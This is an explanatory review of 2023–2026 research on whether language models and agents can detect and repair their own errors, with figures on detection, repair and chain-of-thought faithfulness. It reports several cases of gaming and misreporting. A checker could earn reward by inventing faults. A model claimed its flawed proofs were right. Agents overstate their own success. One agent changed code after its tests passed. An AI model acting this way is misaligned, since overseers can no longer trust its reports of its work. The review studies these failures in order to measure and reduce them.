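The models did less well when they also had to detect the errors. They flagged about 76% of wrong answers, but also about 25% of right ones. Overall, they corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and made 3.9% of the initially right ones wrong. Zhang's formula implies that a procedure with those rates raises accuracy only if fewer than about 73% of the answers were right to begin with.

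Repeating the procedure made the models worse at recognizing right answers, partly because a right answer leaves the process once the model recognizes it. The right answers that remain are ones the model has already failed to recognize.

A model can also repair errors without detecting them. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a Claude model detected only 10% of its errors but corrected 61% of them after several rounds of reflection. Answering a question several times will sometimes produce the right answer by luck. The 61% covers only answers that were initially wrong, so it doesn't show how many right answers the same reflection would have made wrong. The strongest of the three models tested, from DeepSeek, corrected the smallest share of its errors, about five of 30. This suggests that stronger models make errors that are harder to correct, but 30 errors is a small sample.

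*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) examines thousands of solutions written by four open models and concludes that detecting errors seems to be the main obstacle to repairing them, though not the only one. Even when the researchers pointed out where the error was, the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems.

### Recognizing a wrong answer

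Huang and colleagues asked why a model that can correct an answer would not give the right one at first. One reason is that recognizing an answer can be easier than producing it, as it often is for people. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The models learned to tell the right cure from a wrong one before they could name it. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 also recognized some real stock prices and basketball scores that they could not recall.

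A model could approve an outdated answer that it would no longer give itself. When Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact in the training text with a new version, the models began to give the new answer, but when asked about the old one, they still confirmed it as well as the new one.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, looked inside models for signs that they detect their own errors. Their main experiment used Gemma 3 27B and about 7,200 trivia questions. The model answered each question and stated its confidence. It then saw its answer, judged whether it was right, and answered again. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. It judged 98% of its right answers to be right, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

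The researchers then asked what predicts which wrong answers the model will reject. They used a score that is 0.5 for a predictor no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one:

| Predictor | Score |
|---|---|
| Probability the model gave to the words of its answer | 0.48 |
| Confidence the model stated | 0.74 |
| Internal activity just after the answer | 0.89 |

The model's internal activity therefore contains information about its errors that its stated confidence does not reflect. This information is present before the model processes the request to judge the answer. When the researchers corrupted the model's internal record of the answer, restoring the activity just after the answer was enough to recover some of the model's ability to detect errors, which suggests that this activity helps cause the model's judgment of the answer.

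However, these scores measure how well one can predict the model's *verdict* on a wrong answer. A perfect predictor of verdicts would still miss every error that the model misses, which here is most of them. The internal activity was much less useful for predicting repair, with a score of only 0.61 for predicting which of the model's changes to wrong answers would succeed. The model's stated confidence and word probabilities did not help predict this.

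### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

When a model works on a problem harder than a trivia question, it writes out its reasoning and can re-read it. That text may not describe the computation that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it correctly describes what caused the model's output. Written reasoning can be unfaithful in several ways. For example, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models often keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

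Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested this by changing a model's internal activity instead of its text. They gave small models lists of made-up facts and asked questions that required several lookups. For example, if Blick's owner is Grunkum and Grunkum's neighbor is Tavo, they might ask for the neighbor of Blick's owner. The model writes "Grunkum" as its first step and then answers "Tavo".

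The researchers also ran the model on a version of the facts in which Blick's owner is Ferro, whose neighbor is Lomi. They copied the model's internal activity from where it wrote "Ferro" in this run to where it wrote "Grunkum" in the original run. If the written step drives the answer, the model should now answer "Lomi", even though the written step is still "Grunkum".

In Qwen3-4B, copying the model's internal activity into a written step produced the predicted answer for 76.9% of steps, compared with 11.3% when the activity was copied to a random place in the text. Changing the model's internal record of the original fact produced the predicted answer 83% of the time, so the result for written steps was close to the most the method could detect. The usual test, which edits the words and lets the model continue, gave 88.2%. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the share of steps that drove the answer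 fell from 68% on two-step questions to 30% on six-step ones.

The tasks were artificial and the models small, but the design is strong because each intervention was predicted to cause a specific wrong answer that merely disrupting the model would rarely have produced.

How much the written reasoning affects the answer also depends on the difficulty of the problem. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that Gemma 2 9B had solved, inserted a mistake into one written step and had the model continue from there. On GSM8K's fairly easy problems, the mistake led to a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time, and the model ignored the mistake in 94.5% of cases. On a set of harder reasoning problems, it led to a wrong answer 40.9% of the time. Whether a response was classified as ignoring the mistake or correcting it depended heavily on the instructions given to the classifying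 model, but the rates of wrong answers did not.

A model that re-reads its solution may find a real mistake that had no effect on the answer, or find nothing wrong with text that played little part in producing the answer. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to know why the model gave an answer, but less to someone checking a proof. If every step of a written proof is valid, the conclusion is true, however the model came up with it.

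### Training a model to find faults

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and find faults in them. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that, at first, a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one response tended to claim that the proof was right even when a separate checker could easily find flaws.

The researchers first trained the checker. Mathematicians graded sample proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatal flaws. The checker had to list a proof's faults and grade it, and training rewarded grades close to the mathematicians'. But a checker could receive the full reward by giving a bad proof the right grade and inventing the faults. The researchers therefore trained another model to assess whether the faults were real and justified the grade, and included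 its assessments in the checker's reward. The average quality of the checker's reports then rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades did not become less accurate. The new model also measured this quality, so it may have missed some invented faults.

Finally, the group trained a model to write proofs and grade them honestly. The proof's grade counted for 76% of the reward and the model's assessment of its own proof for 24%. If the model gives good reasons for any faults it reports, the rewards work out as follows:

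| Proof | Model's grade for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and rigorous | 1 | 1.00 |
| Complete and rigorous | 0 | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | 1 | 0.00 |

The training rewards a model more for admitting that its proof is flawed than for defending it, and still more for repairing it. The resulting model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, according to the experts who graded its proofs. On problems it did not fully solve, it typically identified the real faults in its proofs. AI systems have since solved much harder problems, but these results showed that training can greatly improve a model's assessment of its own work, even without a formal proof checker.

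For the hardest problems, the model revised its proofs until one passed 64 of its own checks. But repeated checks by the same model tend to miss the same faults. *TCS-BENCH* (2026) reports that when Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted its own proofs in theoretical computer science, its repeated judgments were unanimous 93.4% of the time, and that critiques by a different model separated right proofs from wrong ones well.

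*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that combining differently trained versions of Nvidia's Nemotron can reduce the share of incorrect proofs it accepts. On a set of 300 difficult proofs, one version accepted 4.5% of the incorrect ones. Also requiring approval from a version with further training reduced this to 1.1%, but lowering the threshold for acceptance to 14 out of 16 raised it to 17%.

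Learning to solve problems does not necessarily teach a model to check its solutions. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained some small Qwen models only to solve math problems and others only to judge whether their own solutions were right. The models trained to solve did not become correspondingly better at judging their own solutions, while those trained to judge improved at both tasks. The largest model trained to judge, with 7 billion parameters, solved 38.4% of the test problems, compared with 38.9% for the version trained to solve, and its solutions were about a quarter as long.

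The contrast was weaker when the models judged another model's solutions. The smallest model's accuracy rose by 17 percentage points after practice in judging and hardly at all after practice in solving, but the largest model's rose by 5.0 points after practice in judging and 4.4 after practice in solving. The models needed known right answers during training to learn whether their judgments were correct, though once trained they can check themselves without outside information.

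### Agents that can run their work

AI agents can often run a program and see what happens, which gives them information that the models of 2023 lacked. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models on 89 tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. In one task, an agent had to complete a formal proof that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n*. It wrote a proof and ran the proof assistant Coq, which rejected a step and reported the line. The agent worked out that it had applied an assumption in the wrong direction and rewrote the step, and Coq accepted the revised proof.

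To find out how often this works, the researchers recreated the computer's state at the moment each agent first had a complete solution, then ran the official tests, which the agents could not see. They compared the results with those of each agent's own first check.

The agents checked their solutions 99.5% of the time, without instructions to do so. When a check indicated an error, there really was one 92.7% of the time. But the checks detected only 61.4% of wrong solutions, and the agents repaired only 49.4% of the errors they had detected. Strong and weak models differed in where they had trouble:

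| Model | First solution right | Errors detected | Detected errors repaired | Final solution right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 75.5% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.3% | 66.0% | 32.7% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Average of all ten | 31.9% | 61.4% | 49.4% | 57.3% |

GPT-5.5 detected a smaller share of its errors than Qwen3.5-9B did, but was three times as likely to repair an error it had detected. Its lower detection rate doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 is worse at checking, because a weak model makes more obvious mistakes, such as writing a program that crashes, while a strong model's remaining mistakes are probably harder to notice.

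Only 51.5% of the solutions that passed the agent's own check were right, partly because most of the solutions were wrong to begin with. Out of 100 first solutions, about 32 were right. The checks passed about 29 of those, along with about 26 of the 68 wrong ones. For GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which started with more right solutions, about two-thirds of the solutions that passed were right.

These figures cover only the first check of the first complete solution, and the agents often kept working afterward. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose by 29 percentage points between its first solution and its last. Fixing errors found by the first check accounts for only about 19 of those points, so the rest must have come from later work. On average, the ten models gained 25 points, whereas the 2023 models lost accuracy when they reviewed their answers. Access to a computer probably explains much of the difference,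 though the agents also used far better models. The detection rates are approximate because language models classified what each check had shown and sometimes disagreed with human annotators. The official tests determined whether the solutions were right.

Agents also overestimate how well they have done. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, report that some agents estimated a 77% chance of success on tasks where they succeeded 22% of the time. Agents' estimates tended to separate successes from failures slightly better before they started a task than when they reviewed their finished work. Asking them to look for bugs, rather than to judge whether the work was right, gave the most realistic estimates.

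An agent that can run tests still has to choose good ones. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 failed attempts to write engineering programs, such as simulations of how materials deform under load. In 28.5% of them, the agent had checked its program against a calculation that contained the same error or unsupported assumption. Other tests left out relevant shapes or kinds of load. GPT-5.6 Luna changed part of one program's calculation after its tests had passed, so those tests no longer applied to the program it submitted. *VerifierBench* (2026) compared 19 models at writing programs that check other agents' work. Even the best, GPT-6 Astra, wrote checkers that rejected many valid solutions.

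Training helps here too, especially if it starts from the model's own mistakes. Luo and colleagues had a weaker model complete a solution to each task, then had a stronger model check and repair it. They trained the weaker model only on the stronger model's checks and repairs, which raised the success rates of three Qwen models by 10 to 17 percentage points. Training on the stronger model's own complete solutions helped less, probably because they contain fewer of the mistakes that a weaker model needs to learn to repair. That training also reduced the models' success on a different set of programming tasks by 6 to 26 points, a loss that training on checks and repairs mostly avoided.
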